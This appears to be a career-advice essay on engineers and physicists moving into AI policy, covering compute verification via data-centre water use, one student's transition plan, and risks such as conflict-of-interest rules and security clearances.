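Physicists are used to inferring one quantity from another and working out how wrong the result could be. They could use this skill to study whether water records would let inspectors check how much computing a data centre does. Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, which takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat per kilogram. A site that removed 100 megawatts of heat this way, roughly the heat from 73,000 H100s, would evaporate about 42 kilograms a second, or 3.6 million litres a day.

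A cooling engineer would quickly find weaknesses in this method. Some of the water goes down the drain instead of evaporating, which makes the site look larger than it is, and sites with other cooling systems may use hardly any water. High water use could therefore prompt an investigation, but low use couldn't rule a site out. The physicist would also have to find out who holds the water records and whether an inspector could demand them.

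A physicist will usually need to learn how training clusters work, along with some machine learning and enough programming to analyse data. The most likely jobs are in verification research or in measuring AI trends.

After the first 100 hours, the quantum-hardware student planned to take an online course in photonics (computing and communicating with light) in spring 2021, then do an internship in AI hardware and join a policy reading group. By November, the student would apply for an AAAS policy fellowship starting in September 2022, after graduation. Moving from the course to the first policy job would take about a year and a half, although most of the steps fit around a degree.

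The student also treated each step as a test, so a rejection from AAAS would count as evidence against a policy career. The student's first choice was technical research with limited periods in government, following the example of the physicist Jake Taylor, who helped interest the White House in quantum computing. The second choice was a full-time policy career, and the third was a quantum-computing job. The student wrote this before taking the later steps, so the account is a good model for planning a move but not evidence that such plans work.

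### Risks after the move

Technical knowledge goes out of date. The student's post listed companies working on photonic chips, but by June 2023, little more than two years later, the student had deleted the list as "quite out of date". Knowledge of particular products ages fastest, while statistics and the physics of heat hardly age. Someone in a policy job can keep up by reviewing technical papers or returning to industry for a while.

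Funding can also disappear. GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million, but it and several of the other institutes depend partly on Coefficient Giving. If that funder cut its grants, an engineer could lose a job just as similar employers were cutting staff. Government posts depend on budgets and elections instead. 80,000 Hours also warns that the pay gap with industry widens with seniority, so engineers who move later in their careers give up more pay.

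Conflict-of-interest rules can make a move into government expensive. US federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A former Nvidia engineer who joined the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably have to sell their Nvidia shares or stay out of decisions about Nvidia, and so out of much of the agency's chip work. Anyone considering a public post should ask how the rules treat their shares, consulting income and recent employers before they resign from their current job.

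Some government jobs also require a security clearance, which is hard to get and takes time. *Techies Wanted* warns that most jobs in the US executive branch exclude anyone who has used illegal drugs in the past 12 months, including marijuana, even where state law allows it. Congressional offices are usually more flexible. Applicants are safer keeping their current job until the clearance comes through, unless the employer confirms that they can start on unclassified work.

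The work will disappoint some engineers. They may spend more time writing and talking about technical subjects than building anything, and in many executive branch posts, most of the work is unrelated to AI risk. A candidate can check this by asking someone on the team what they did in the past week.

### Should a strong engineer stay in engineering?

*Techies Wanted* supports this career move, but it also says that a bachelor's degree in computer science with a couple of AI classes is enough for many think-tank jobs. Critics can argue from this that an engineer who could design better safeguards for models would be wasting rare skills on work that a recent graduate could do. They can add that the engineer would earn less and have less to donate.

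This argument is convincing for general policy analyst jobs, which attract plenty of capable applicants. It is much weaker for jobs in chip rules, hardware security and frontier model inspections, where a regulator without specialists may not notice that a company's answer is implausible. Staying in engineering isn't always safer for the world either. The quantum-hardware student noted that work on AI hardware could speed up AI without making it safer.

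Engineers can also advise researchers while keeping their industry jobs. One researcher had struggled to get time with hardware experts and wanted more people in industry to be available as advisers. An engineer who gave ten hours a month would provide 120 hours of advice a year, and their job would keep their knowledge current. They would have to tell readers who employs them, though, and a chipmaker may not let its staff comment publicly on export rules.
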